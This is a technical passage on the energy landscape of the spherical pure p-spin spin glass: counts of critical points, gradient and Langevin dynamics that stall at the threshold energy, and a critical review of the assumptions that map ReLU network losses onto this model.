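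In the model, the minima lie in a band whose width in energy density is E_0 − E_∞. This width depends only on p, so it does not shrink as N grows, and in total energy the band widens in proportion to N. Choromanska and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their theory and experiments that the band gets smaller as the network grows. The scatter of the minima around the threshold does shrink as N grows, because the fraction lying any fixed distance below it falls exponentially.

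### From average counts to typical counts

All the counts so far are averages over draws of the couplings, and in related models a few exceptional draws dominate the average. Auffinger and Ben Arous describe models that mix terms of different degrees, in which the average number of minima is exponentially large even below the true ground-state energy, where a typical landscape has none.

Subag (2015), in *The Complexity of Spherical p-Spin Models*, ruled this out for the pure model by computing the average of the squared count. The squared count is the number of ordered pairs of critical points, so the Kac–Rice formula applies again, now to two points with overlap r. The calculation involves two correlated random matrices and gives a growth rate for the number of pairs at each overlap. If that rate is highest at r = 0, almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular. The statistics at two such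 points are nearly independent, so the average of the square grows at the same rate as the square of the average.

Subag shows that the rate is highest at r = 0 when |u| is below √(2(p−1)log(p−1)/(p−2)). The parabola in Θ_p would reach zero at this level if it continued below the threshold. The level always exceeds E_0, though only narrowly for p = 3 (1.665 against 1.657).

A finer analysis proves the main theorem, which states that for every p ≥ 3 and every energy density u between −E_0 and −E_∞, the number of critical points below u divided by its average tends to 1 in probability. Minima far outnumber other critical points in this range, so the result holds for them too. The theorem also establishes that the ground state level is exactly −E_0 for all p ≥ 3. Auffinger and colleagues had proved this only for even p, using the Parisi formula for the free energy of spin glasses. For odd p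 they had only the bound from Markov's inequality, so the value 1.657 for p = 3 was only an upper bound on the depth.

Less is proven above the threshold. Subag proves that, for every energy above −E_0, the average of the squared count has twice the exponential growth rate of the average count. The ratio of the average squared count to the square of the average count can therefore still grow, but only more slowly than any exponential. Subag and Zeitouni (2021), in *Concentration of the Complexity of Spherical Pure p-Spin Models at Arbitrary Energies*, prove the stronger result that the count divided by its average tends to 1, for p ≥ 32. They expect this to hold from p = 3 but have no proof. The proof is difficult because zero lies inside the semicircle above the threshold, and eigenvalues close to zero make the determinants hard to control. Subag's 2026 survey still gives 32 as the proven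 limit.

In *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model*, Auffinger and Gold (2020) match the growth rates for saddles of a fixed index at every energy density between −E_k and −E_∞. They also state that the ratio tends to 1, but only sketch the proof.

The survey also describes the distribution of the lowest critical values, which Subag and Zeitouni found. On the scale of total energy, these values look like points scattered at random with a density that grows exponentially with energy. The growth rate is the slope of Θ_p at −E_0. For p = 3 it is about 0.625, so the gap between the two lowest minima averages about 1.6 units of total energy, however large N is. Other minima therefore have nearly the same energy as the deepest one, and according to Subag's results they lie at nearly perpendicular positions on the sphere.

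By the same theorem, the lowest minimum lies above −NE_0 by (log N)/(2 × 0.625), up to an additive constant. At N = 1000 the logarithmic term is 5.5 units, more than the width of the lowest layer. A simulation with 1000 variables or fewer could hardly resolve the layers.

### Couplings that are not Gaussian

The derivation uses Gaussian couplings at every step, but the randomness in a network's loss comes from data. Three papers from 2026 test how much the count depends on the Gaussian assumption.

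Chen, Lu and Sen (2026), in *Universality of Annealed Complexity in the Spherical Pure p-Spin Model*, mix each Gaussian coupling with an independent non-Gaussian variable. If that variable is strictly subgaussian, as random signs ±1 are, the average number of critical points grows at the same rate as with purely Gaussian couplings. Strictly subgaussian roughly means that the variable's tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with the same variance. Some Gaussian part must remain, however small. With random signs alone, there is a tiny chance that every coupling is +1, which makes H proportional to (Σσ_i)^p. Every point whose coordinates sum to zero is then critical, so the average number of critical points is infinite.

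Kivimae and McKenna allow heavier tails in *A Universal Lower Bound for the Complexity of Gaussian-Divisible Spin Glasses* (2026) and show that the average number of critical points grows at least as fast as in the Gaussian case when a Gaussian part is present.

Kim constructs bounded couplings whose first 2p moments match those of a Gaussian. With these couplings, the average number of critical points in some range of energies grows at a strictly higher exponential rate in N than it does with Gaussian couplings. The extra points come from configurations concentrated on about N^(1/p) coordinates. Only about N couplings involve these coordinates alone, and if all of them happen to be large and of the same sign, they contribute an energy of order N. The probability of this is only exponentially small, so such cases can dominate an average of exponentially large counts. Because the result concerns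 the average, it leaves open whether a typical landscape with these couplings has more critical points than a Gaussian one.

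## Where gradient descent and noisy dynamics stop

Nearly all minima of the pure model lie close to the threshold, but that alone does not determine where descent ends. The probability that descent from a random start reaches a given minimum is the share of the sphere covered by that minimum's basin of attraction, the set of points from which descent flows into it. Suppose a landscape has a million shallow minima whose basins together cover 1% of the sphere, and one deep minimum whose basin covers the rest. A minimum picked uniformly at random would almost certainly be shallow, but descent from a random start would reach the deep one 99% of the time. The Kac–Rice formula uses only the energy, gradient and Hessian at the critical points, so it contains no information about basins.

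Descent slows near critical points, and with many variables a run of realistic length may stop before it comes close to any minimum. Predicting the final energy therefore requires following the trajectory. In the pure model, trajectories stall at the energy where most minima lie, but in models that mix several degrees the two energies can differ.

### Two functions that describe the whole motion

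Under Langevin dynamics each variable moves according to

dσ_i/dt = −∂H/∂σ_i − μ(t)σ_i + noise,

where μ(t) keeps the configuration on the sphere and the noise is an independent random push on each variable, with variance 2T per unit of time at temperature T. Gradient flow is the case T = 0. If T is positive and N is fixed, the configuration eventually follows the Gibbs distribution, in which a configuration's probability is proportional to e^(−H/T). At low temperature this distribution concentrates near the ground state, so noisy descent would find the global minimum if one could wait long enough.

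In 1993 Cugliandolo and Kurchan solved the dynamics on shorter timescales in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*. They let N go to infinity before looking at long times, so their solution describes times that do not grow with N. It uses two functions of two times. The correlation C(t,t′) is the overlap between the configurations at times t and t′. The response R(t,t′) is the average change in a variable at time t per unit of a small push on it at the earlier time t′.

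These two functions are enough because the model is mean-field. The force on one variable is a sum of a huge number of small terms, so for large N it behaves like Gaussian noise, and its covariance between times t and s is pC(t,s)^(p−1). There is also a feedback term: a change in one variable shifts all the others slightly, and they act back on it later, with a strength that depends on R. Pacco derives the resulting equation for a single representative variable. Averaging it gives a closed system, which for t > t′ and a random start reads, in the convention used here,

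∂C(t,t′)/∂t = −μ(t)C(t,t′) + p(p−1) ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) C(t,s)^(p−2) C(s,t′) ds + p ∫₀^t′ C(t,s)^(p−1) R(t′,s) ds,

∂R(t,t′)/∂t = −μ(t)R(t,t′) + p(p−1) ∫_t′^t R(t,s) C(t,s)^(p−2) R(s,t′) ds,

μ(t) = T + p² ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) C(t,s)^(p−1) ds.

The couplings and N have both disappeared. The energy density follows from the same two functions:

u(t) = −p ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) C(t,s)^(p−1) ds.

The energy u(t) starts at zero because a random configuration is unrelated to the couplings, and it becomes negative only as the configuration responds to them. At first the response R and the correlation C are both close to 1, so u(t) ≈ −pt. For p = 3, descent at this rate would reach the threshold energy at t = 0.54, but it slows long before then.

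### Aging and the loss of memory

At high temperature, the solution reaches equilibrium in a time that does not depend on N. Below a certain temperature (about 0.87 for p = 3), it never reaches equilibrium, and Cugliandolo and Kurchan found that the correlation then falls in two stages.

When t − t′ is short compared with t, the correlation falls from 1 to a plateau q, as it would in equilibrium. The plateau satisfies T² = p(p−1)q^(p−2)(1−q)², which gives q ≈ 1 − 0.41T for p = 3 at low temperature. The drop of 0.41T matches the thermal spread that the semicircle law gave for a marginal minimum, so over short times the system moves as if confined to such a minimum.

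Over longer periods the correlation continues to fall, as

C(t,t′) = q(t′/t)^ν,

with an exponent ν between 0 and 1 that their paper leaves undetermined. Only the ratio of the two times matters. If a system of age 100 needs another 100 units of time to lose a certain share of its correlation, a system of age 1000 needs another 1000. This is aging: the older the system, the more slowly it changes.

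If t′ stays fixed while t grows, the correlation tends to zero, so the configuration at time t becomes nearly perpendicular to the one at any fixed earlier time, including the starting point. The system never settles into one minimum, however slowly it moves. Physicists call this weak ergodicity breaking.

The energy nevertheless converges, and its long-time limit tends to the threshold, −2√((p−1)/p), as the temperature goes to zero. At a small positive temperature, thermal motion adds about T/2 per variable, so for p = 3 and T = 0.1 the limit is −1.58 instead of −1.633. Cugliandolo and Kurchan solved the equations without using the landscape, so the agreement between their zero-temperature limit and the level at which the semicircle touches zero is a check on both calculations. Pacco also integrated the equations numerically for gradient descent with p = 3 and found that the energy converges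 to the same level.

### Slowing down without barriers

*DYNAMITE* (Lang, Citro and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for gradient flow with p = 3 from a random start, the energy's distance to the threshold shrinks as t^(−2/3). The computation needed for direct numerical solution grows as the cube of the time simulated, which makes long times hard to reach. The paper's program can reach times of order 10^7, compared with about 10^3 for earlier reliable methods.

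One explanation for the −2/3 exponent is that downhill directions become rarer near the threshold. At a distance ε above the threshold, the share of downhill directions is proportional to ε^(3/2). If the time t needed to make further progress is inversely proportional to this share, then t grows as ε^(−3/2), and ε falls as t^(−2/3). Reaching a tenth of the distance therefore takes about 32 times as long. The argument treats motion near a saddle as a random walk, which only roughly describes noiseless descent, so the numerical exponent is the stronger evidence.

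The same exponent shows how the energy can converge while the configuration does not. Under gradient flow, the energy density falls at a rate equal to the squared speed per variable. If ε falls as t^(−2/3), its rate of change falls as t^(−5/3), and the speed as t^(−5/6). The path length, the integral of the speed, then grows without limit as t^(1/6), so slowly that doubling it takes 64 times as long.

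Energy barriers do not cause this slowdown. Crossing a barrier requires noise, so a system held up by barriers would stop completely at zero temperature, but gradient flow keeps descending. For large N, the pure model also has no minima above the threshold that could trap the system. *Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics* (Lang, Sachdev and Diehl, 2025) describes mean-field spin glasses as getting stuck in saddles, not in local minima. Pacco instead attributes the trapping to the marginal minima at the threshold. Both descriptions give the same energy, but when N is infinite the trajectory approaches those minima from above and does not reach them in any finite time.

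At finite N, descent eventually reaches a minimum. Downhill directions become fewer as descent approaches the threshold, but this description fails once their expected number drops below one, at a distance of order N^(−2/3) above the threshold. For p = 3 and N = 1000, that distance is about 0.02, nearly as large as the gap between the threshold and the ground state. A simulation of this size can therefore show the approximate energy at which descent stops, but not whether it stops exactly at the threshold.

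### Sellke's theorem

Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution relies on an assumed form for C and R at long times. Mathematicians later proved that the equations are correct, but for p ≥ 3 at low temperature they could prove little about the solutions beyond existence and uniqueness. Sellke therefore proved the energy prediction without solving the equations.

Sellke keeps the strength of the noise fixed and multiplies the gradient by β, which is large when the temperature is low. With signs converted to minimisation, the theorem has two parts:

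- For every margin η > 0 there is a time t_0 and a value β_0, depending only on p and η, such that for every β above β_0 and every large N the energy density is below −E_∞ + η from time t_0 onwards, for a period exponentially long in N. This holds from any start, even one chosen with knowledge of the couplings.
- If the start is independent of the couplings, then for any fixed β and any fixed time t_1 the energy density stays above −E_∞ until t_1, provided that N is large enough. It even stays above by a small margin that depends on β and p but not on t_1.

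Each part can fail only with a probability exponentially small in N. N must go to infinity before the running time and β become large. If N stayed fixed while the running time went to infinity, the system would reach the Gibbs distribution and, at low temperature, energies well below the threshold.

The independence condition in the second part is also necessary, because a run that starts in the ground state at low temperature begins below the threshold.

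### Why the dynamics reach the threshold

Low-temperature dynamics lose energy where the gradient is large. This is harder to show near a saddle, where the gradient almost vanishes. If the energy density is above the threshold by a fixed margin, then for some ε > 0, at least a fraction ε of the Hessian's eigenvalues are below −ε. Sellke approximates the energy near the saddle by a quadratic, which separates the motion into independent motions along the Hessian's eigenvectors.

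In an uphill direction, the slope pulls the system back against the noise, which limits the rise in energy. In a downhill direction, the noise causes a small displacement that then grows exponentially. After a time K/β, the total rise per variable is at most of order K/β, while the total fall is at least of order ε(e^(Kε/2) − 1)/β. The exponential eventually exceeds the linear term, so for large enough K the energy falls by at least N/β. The error of the quadratic approximation is of order N/β^(3/2), which is smaller than this fall when β is large.

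This step can be too short or too long. At an exact saddle of negative energy, the average curvature is positive, so the noise at first raises the total energy. The few downhill directions make up for this rise only after a time of order 1/β. If the step lasts much longer, the displacements become too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

After allowing for the approximation error, the energy density falls by at least 1/(2β) in a time K/β. The average rate is therefore at least 1/(2K), which depends on neither β nor N. Since the energy density cannot fall below its ground-state value, repeating the step must bring the system within η of the threshold in a time that does not depend on N.

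This part of the proof applies to any energy function whose first three derivatives satisfy suitable bounds, not just the p-spin model. It shows that low-temperature Langevin dynamics descend at least to the level of the highest approximate local minimum. An approximate local minimum is a point where the gradient is small and only a small share of directions lead appreciably downhill. The pure model is special in having no such points above the threshold.

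### Why they cannot pass it quickly

The other half of the proof concerns a broad class of algorithms, each treated as a function that takes the couplings and returns a configuration. An algorithm is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the couplings by a distance d moves the output by at most Ld. The result applies when L stays bounded as N grows.

Finding the exact global minimum violates this condition. For p = 3, the two lowest minima are nearly perpendicular and differ by about 1.6 units of total energy on average. At N = 1000, the vector of couplings has norm about 30,000, but moving it a distance of 0.04 in the right direction is enough to change which minimum is lower. The global minimum then jumps by a distance of about 45, over 1000 times the change in the couplings. This ratio grows in proportion to N.

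Huang and Sellke proved that for even p no algorithm with a bounded Lipschitz constant can get below the threshold by any fixed margin, except with exponentially small probability, and they later extended the result to odd p. In the proof, they run the algorithm on many sets of couplings that share some of their randomness in a branching, tree-like pattern. Because the algorithm is stable, its outputs also branch in a controlled way, and Huang and Sellke can choose the pattern of overlaps between them. For a suitable pattern, no collection of configurations with those overlaps has an average energy appreciably below the threshold. The algorithmic bound E_alg therefore equals the threshold in the pure model.

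To apply this result to Langevin dynamics, Sellke compares two runs with the same start and the same noise but slightly different couplings. If the noise acts identically on both runs, it cancels from their difference, and the distance between them grows at most exponentially in time. The output after a fixed time is therefore Lipschitz in the couplings, with a constant that does not depend on N. On the sphere, the noise does not cancel exactly because it must stay tangent to the surface. Sellke therefore replaces the strict constraint with a steep energy penalty for leaving the sphere, and shows that the two versions of the dynamics stay close. The same comparison also establishes the Cugliandolo–Kurchan equations for the strictly spherical dynamics.

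Because the bound on L grows exponentially with the running time, it reaches a power of N once the running time is of order log N, and the hardness result no longer applies. Sellke's theorem therefore does not rule out energies below the threshold at times that grow with N.

Sellke's theorem also does not show that gradient flow, the case closest to ordinary gradient descent, gets within η of the threshold in a time independent of N. This is because, in Sellke's units, Langevin dynamics run for time t_0 correspond to gradient flow run for time βt_0, which diverges as the noise goes to zero. The stability argument needs no noise, so gradient flow from an independent start also cannot pass the threshold in a fixed time. The evidence that it reaches the threshold comes from the Cugliandolo–Kurchan solution and the numerical work. The theorem does not prove aging or the exponent 2/3 either.

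### Exponentially long times

Cugliandolo and Kurchan note that, below the threshold, barriers of height proportional to N separate the minima, and that these barriers shrink to nothing as the energy rises to the threshold. The system can cross a barrier of height NB only if noise happens to supply that much energy, which takes a time of order e^(NB/T). Physicists call this activated escape.

The spectral gap is a standard measure of the slowest relaxation. Its inverse is the longest time any property of the system needs to approach its equilibrium value. Gheissari and Jagannath proved in 2019 that this time grows exponentially with N at low temperature. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, from September 2026, relates the growth rate to the levels of the landscape. For the pure model, its results cover even values of p from 4 upwards, where H(−σ) =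 H(σ), so every deep minimum has a mirror image on the opposite side of the sphere.

A simple lower bound on the relaxation time comes from taking the temperature to zero at fixed N and then letting N grow. To leading order in the exponent, the relaxation time is at least e^(N(E_0−E_1)/T), where N(E_0 − E_1) is the minimum energy climb out of a ground state, set by the levels of the lowest saddles. For p = 4 the minimum climb per variable, E_0 − E_1, is only about 0.011, but the exponent is large because this is multiplied by N. With N = 1000, the barrier is at least 11 units of energy.

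At a fixed temperature, the growth rate is at least F − E_1/T, where F is the growth rate, per variable, of the average of e^(−H/T) over the sphere. Only a tiny part of the sphere lies near the ground state, so F is smaller than E_0/T and this bound is weaker. A low-temperature estimate of F suggests that for p = 4 the bound is positive only below a temperature of about 1/400, while aging already sets in at about 0.77.

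The paper's main result adds up the contributions of exponentially many saddles. For a single saddle, the Eyring–Kramers formula gives the escape rate as e^(−ΔE/T), where ΔE is the height of the saddle above the minimum, times a factor that depends on the curvatures. Higher saddles each contribute less to the escape rate but are more numerous, so the total depends on both effects. At low enough temperature, the lowest saddles dominate the sum. The resulting bound recovers most of what the simpler fixed-temperature bound loses, and its leading terms reduce to (E_0 − E_1)/T. However, the proof gives no explicit values for some of its constants, so it does not establish this improvement at any particular temperature.

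All three results are lower bounds on the relaxation time. They give no upper limit and do not identify which saddles the system crosses. They also do not show that a run from a random start stays near the threshold for an exponentially long time. The slow process behind the bounds is the transfer of probability from deep minima to their mirror images, and a uniformly random start is already balanced between the two sides, so it never has to make that transfer. An earlier version of the paper claimed that aging from a random start lasts for exponential times, but the author withdrew the claim. The bounds do not settle how far below the threshold a random start can get in a time that grows with N.

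### The prediction for training

If a network's loss behaved like the pure model, independent training runs should end at almost the same loss. Sellke shows that at any fixed time the energy density is within any given margin of a predictable value, except with a probability exponentially small in N. Because the model looks the same in every direction, that value is the same for every starting point chosen independently of the couplings. The final configurations can be far apart, but their losses should vary less as the network grows.

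The common level should also lie above the lowest possible loss by an energy density of E_0 − E_∞, and a larger network would not close this gap. Longer training would bring the loss closer to the threshold along a slow power law, but would not take it appreciably below the threshold in any time independent of N.

In the pure model, first running at a higher temperature for a fixed time does not change the final energy, although it can in mixed models. The exception to this independence from the start is a starting point drawn from the Gibbs distribution below the temperature at which aging sets in. Lang and colleagues (2025) report that the pure model then relaxes, without aging, into a minimum near that point. Such a starting point already contains detailed information about the couplings. Among runs from ordinary random initialisations, one that ends lower in energy than the others by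 a fixed margin should be exponentially rare.

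## How a ReLU network was turned into a p-spin Hamiltonian

The predictions for training hold only if a network's loss behaves like the pure model. Choromanska and colleagues argued that it does. They wrote a network's output as a polynomial in its weights, then simplified the polynomial until it matched the p-spin Hamiltonian. In this section, H is the number of layers of weights, as in their paper, not the Hamiltonian.

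### The output as a sum over paths

The network sorts inputs into two classes. It takes d numbers, passes them through H − 1 hidden layers and produces one output. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by the weights on its connections and adds up the results. It then applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero.

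A ReLU unit therefore either passes its total on or blocks it. Multiplying out the layers gives

Y = q Σ X_path A_path w^(1) w^(2) ⋯ w^(H),

where the sum runs over all paths from an input to the output through one unit in each hidden layer. X_path is the input at which the path starts, and the w's are the H weights along it. A_path is a switch, equal to 1 if every unit on the path is on and 0 otherwise, and q is a normalising constant. So far nothing is approximate. As long as no switch flips, Y is a polynomial in which every term has degree H.

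A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output has H = 3, with 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000 paths and 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 weights. In the paper, Ψ is the number of paths and Λ is its H-th root, which is 10 here. In the final mapping, Λ becomes the number of variables and H becomes the degree.

The polynomial still differs from a p-spin Hamiltonian. It contains only 1000 of the 9.3 million ordered products of three weights, and these 1000 terms share just ten different inputs. The switches also flip as the weights change.

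### A separate input for every path

Choromanska and colleagues assume the inputs are standard Gaussians. In the small network, each input starts 100 paths and has the same value on all of them. They replace these copies with independent Gaussians, one for each path, so 1000 independent numbers replace the original ten.

They acknowledge that real networks contain strong dependencies. They defend the step by saying that no theory of network training existed with or without the dependencies, and that their simulations of the two systems look alike. They also note that statistical learning theory relies heavily on independence. This comparison is weak because learning theory usually assumes that different examples are independent, not that one example has a different value on each path.

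Treating the couplings as independent requires far more randomness than a data set contains. A network with 1000 inputs and two hidden layers of 1000 units has Λ = 1000 and a billion paths, so the model has a billion independent couplings. A data set of 60,000 examples with 1000 inputs each contains only 60 million numbers.

It also makes the arrangement of critical points statistically the same for one example as for 60,000. The loss below is linear in the output, so averaging over m independent examples means averaging m independent Gaussian landscapes. The result is a Gaussian landscape of the same form, with its variance divided by m.

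### Averaging the switches

Next, Choromanska and colleagues treat each switch A_path as a random variable that equals 1 with the same probability ρ on every path, independently of the inputs. Averaging over these variables replaces every A_path with ρ. This removes the nonlinearity and leaves ρ times the output of a linear network.

In a real network, the inputs and weights determine the switches, and many switches depend on the same units. In the small example, 1000 switches depend on whether just 21 units, counting the output unit, are on or off. The output ReLU also keeps the original network's output from being negative, whereas the averaged version's output is negative as often as it is positive.

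If the switches were independent flips with one common probability, as assumed, every unit would be on for about the same share of inputs, and every input would turn on about the same share of units. To test this, Baskerville and colleagues measured both shares in fully connected and convolutional networks, with random weights and after training to at least 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

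In ReLU networks, the share of units that were on varied little from input to input, except in trained fully connected networks given random noise. The share of inputs that turned on a given unit varied widely from unit to unit, except in the fully connected network with random weights and random inputs. So on real data, units differ too much to fit the assumption that they all have the same probability of being on. Baskerville and colleagues call this assumption the "weakest link" of both their own work and the original derivation. Even equal shares would not have proved that units are independent, because units that are on equally often can still switch together.

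### Fewer weights, spread evenly over the network

A p-spin Hamiltonian contains every ordered product of p variables, including powers of a single variable. In a network, each path takes one weight from each layer, so no weight multiplies itself. Choromanska and colleagues remove this difference by assuming that the network has only Λ distinct weight values, which many connections share, and that these values are spread so evenly that every ordered product of H of them occurs equally often.

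Λ is 10 because 10 distinct weights give 10³ = 1000 ordered products of three, and the 1000 paths supply each exactly once. Eleven weights would give 1331 products, too many for the paths to cover.

To support weight sharing, "The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" cites experiments in which up to 95 per cent of a large network's parameters were redundant. Reducing 210 weights to 10 removes just over 95 per cent, but wider networks need a larger share of their weights to be redundant. In the network with layers of 1000 units, the mapping keeps 1000 of 2,001,000 weights, so 99.95 per cent would have to be redundant.

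They also trained a network while restricting each weight to one of three values, and lost less than 2.5 per cent in accuracy. This tests a different kind of weight sharing from the p-spin model's, because training could change which of the three fixed values each connection took, whereas the model fixes which connections share a value and lets only the values change.

Two theorems in the paper bound the error of these steps. In the first, if the reduced network classifies at most a share ε of the examples differently from the original, the correlation between the two networks' predicted classes is at least (1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε), or 0.90 for ε = 0.025. The paper infers that ε is small from a small difference in accuracy, but two networks that are each right on 90 per cent of examples can disagree on 20 per cent. In the second, if the frequencies of the products are within a factor c of uniform,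 the correlation between the outputs is at least 1/c², which is only 0.25 for c = 2.

Even a high correlation would not show that two landscapes have similar critical points. Between −1 and 1, the functions x² and x² + 0.01 sin(1000x) have a correlation above 0.999, but the first has one critical point and the second has more than 600.

### The sphere

The authors then assume, without a separate argument, that the squares of the Λ weights have a fixed sum. Baskerville and colleagues consider this assumption easy to justify as weight regularisation, the common practice of adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

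However, a penalty is not enough. Multiplying all weights by t multiplies the degree-H polynomial by t^H and the penalty by t². For H ≥ 3, the total therefore falls without limit in any direction where the polynomial is negative, because the polynomial eventually outweighs the penalty. A real loss cannot fall below zero, but the last step of the mapping removes that lower bound, so the mapping needs a hard constraint.

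### A loss that is linear in the output

Ŷ is the network's output after all these replacements. The paper treats two loss functions, one of which is the absolute loss |Y_t − Ŷ|, where Y_t is the correct label. The paper sets the labels to S or −S, where S is the largest output the network can produce for any weights on the sphere. Since Ŷ never exceeds S, the loss is S − Ŷ for the label S and S + Ŷ for the label −S.

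This choice puts the label far from a typical output. With H = 3 and Λ = 1000, the largest output is about 52 times the typical one, by the ground state level found earlier. In the model, the loss reaches zero only at the ground state. An ordinary label lies well within the network's range, so many settings of the weights can produce it exactly, and the loss rises again if the output overshoots.

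The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − Y_t Ŷ) with labels ±1. It is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, so an example classified this well no longer affects the weights. The derivation replaces the maximum with another coin flip, independent of Ŷ. On average the loss becomes a constant times 1 − Y_t Ŷ, so a well-classified example affects the weights as strongly as a misclassified one.

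Because Ŷ is a symmetric Gaussian quantity, multiplying it by −1 does not change its distribution, so the labels drop out as well. Without the constants, and with the weights rescaled, the loss is

Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i1…iH} w_{i1} ⋯ w_{iH},

with the squares of the w's adding up to Λ. This is the pure Hamiltonian, with Λ in place of N and H in place of p.

The networks that Choromanska and colleagues trained on shrunken MNIST images all have one hidden layer, so H = 2 by these definitions. One of the smallest has 100 inputs and 25 hidden units. With a single output, it has 2500 paths, 2525 weights and Λ = 50. For H = 2, as shown earlier, both minima of the model are global and the ground state coincides with the threshold, so there is no band. The paper's plots of the band use H = 3, so they describe a different model from the one its mapping assigns to the trained networks.

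### Which steps create the traps

Undoing some of the steps shows where the many local minima come from. Keep the averaged switches, the linear loss and the sphere, but give each input the same value on all its paths and each connection its own weight. Averaged over a data set with labels ±1, the loss is then, up to constants,

−c W_1 W_2 ⋯ W_H.

Here W_k is the matrix of weights in layer k, and c is a row vector of length d whose i-th entry is the average of the i-th input times the label. For the network with 1000 units per layer, the data now enter through 1000 numbers instead of a billion.

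If c is not zero, every local minimum of this function on the sphere is global. At a critical point where the product is nonzero, each layer aligns with its neighbours and all layers have the same norm, so the product equals plus or minus its largest possible value. At every other critical point the product is zero. The product is linear in each weight, so its average over a small ball around any point equals its value at the centre. A point where the product is zero therefore has both positive and negative values nearby and cannot be a minimum.

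The p-spin model's exponentially many minima depend on the independent couplings and the shared weights. Neither the network's depth nor the averaged ReLU produces them.

### The open problem and Kawaguchi's reply

In *Open Problem* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous asked whether one could drop some of the assumptions and so establish a stronger connection between the network's loss and the p-spin Hamiltonian. They maintained that the empirical evidence suggested the connection was real.

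*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) counts seven assumptions in the original argument and observes that the labels and the nonlinearity do not appear in the final loss. It keeps only parts of two assumptions, namely that all switches have the same probability of being on and that they are independent of the inputs and weights. Its model uses the squared error loss, keeps the data, the labels and the separate weights of each layer, allows any number of outputs, and does not constrain the weights to a sphere.

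Averaging over the ReLUs' on/off switches turns the network into a deep linear network, whose output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. Under mild conditions on the data, Kawaguchi proves that every local minimum of this network's loss is global and that every other critical point is a saddle. This result needs fewer assumptions than the p-spin reduction, and it rules out the non-global minima that the p-spin model places in a band of energies.

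The saddles can still be a problem. With one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction of negative curvature, but with two or more there are "bad" saddles that have none. With one weight per layer and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)² for one hidden layer and ½(1 − abc)² for two. At zero weights, the first loss has a curvature of −1 along the direction a = b. The second has zero curvature in every direction because abc is third order in the weights, although the loss falls when all three weights become slightly positive.

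Kawaguchi's reply removes most of the doubtful assumptions but leaves out the nonlinearity. It averages the output over the ReLU switches before comparing it with the label. Averaging the squared error itself would add the variance of the output over the switches, which depends on the weights and could change the landscape. The result is therefore a theorem about linear networks, and it extends to ReLU networks only as far as the switch assumption holds.

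### Other ways of making the connection

Chaudhari and Soatto (2015), in *On the energy landscape of deep networks*, address the independence of the paths by considering networks whose weights are random and mostly zero. In a network with three hidden layers of 1000 units, each unit has about ten nonzero weights on average. Paths that share inputs are still dependent, but Chaudhari and Soatto argue that these contribute little to the loss, which again takes the p-spin form.

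Their argument makes assumptions of its own. The weights must take values from a finite set whose size is proportional to the width of a layer, and the spins are these values rather than the weights themselves. The argument also needs the spherical constraint. It replaces the independence assumption with random weights, which is natural before training, but training changes the weights in response to the data and may not keep them random.

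Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, extend the mapping to networks in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. A signal can then skip layers, so paths have different lengths and the polynomial has terms of every degree up to H. The loss becomes a mixed model in which the coefficient of the degree-r terms is proportional to

C(H−1, r−1) β^r,

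where C(H−1, r−1) is the number of ways to choose the layers that the path does not skip, and β grows with the size of the weights.

In a deep network with H layers, nearly all of the mixture's weight falls on degrees close to Hβ/(1+β). With a common weight initialisation, β equals the probability that a unit is on. If β is one half, a residual network with 100 layers starts out much like a model of degree 33. Littwin and Wolf find that the network's weights grow during training, which moves the mixture towards higher degrees.

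They also state that, among all mixtures of degrees up to H, the pure model of degree H has the most critical points of any fixed index. Their printed proof uses a wrong minimum, but the result is correct. The growth rate of the average number is

½ log x − (x−1)/(x+1),

where x is a weighted average of r − 1 over the degrees present. This expression increases with x, and x is largest when only degree H is present. For the 100-layer example, the rate is about 0.8 per variable at initialisation, compared with 1.3 for the pure model. This extension covers a more realistic architecture but inherits the original assumptions, of which Littwin and Wolf say plainly that they "do not hold".

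Baskerville and colleagues extend the derivation beyond ReLU by approximating any reasonable activation function with a piecewise linear one. Unlike the pieces of a ReLU, these pieces generally have nonzero intercepts, which add constants to the signal. Each constant starts new paths inside the network that contain no input and fewer than H weights. The loss is then the p-spin polynomial plus a non-random term.

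They find that the growth rates of the total number of critical points are unchanged, but the layers of the band are slightly less distinct. Between −E_0 and −E_1, where the pure model has only minima, their bounds also allow saddles of index 1 and 2. They conclude that the original result does not depend on a peculiarity of ReLU, but that the model is insensitive to a design choice that affects training in practice. They also extend the argument to several outputs and to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, by again replacing a maximum with a random choice that is independent of the inputs once the label is known.

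The extra term sums products over all combinations of weights, so it factorises into powers of the sum of the Λ weights. It therefore depends only on the component along the direction in which all weights are equal, contrary to the paper's claim that it singles out no direction on the sphere. At a typical point, the sum is of order √Λ and the term is small. Where all weights equal 1, the sum is Λ, and the term is as large as the lowest values of the random part for H = 3 and larger for H ≥ 4. The calculation evaluates the term at one point where it is small, so it does not establish that the ground state level stays the same.

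*Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) applies the approach to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The model consists of two interacting spin glasses, so it can represent two competing losses, which a single Hamiltonian cannot.

### Does depth make training easier?

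Researchers have also used the mapping to explain why deep networks train well. Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, keep the number of weights fixed and vary the number of layers. If the inputs and all hidden layers have the same width, that width equals Λ, and M weights in total give

Λ = (√(4M(H−1) + 1) − 1)/(2(H−1)).

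(The printed formula has +1 instead of −1 at the end of the numerator.) A deeper network is therefore narrower, so its Hamiltonian has a higher degree but fewer variables.

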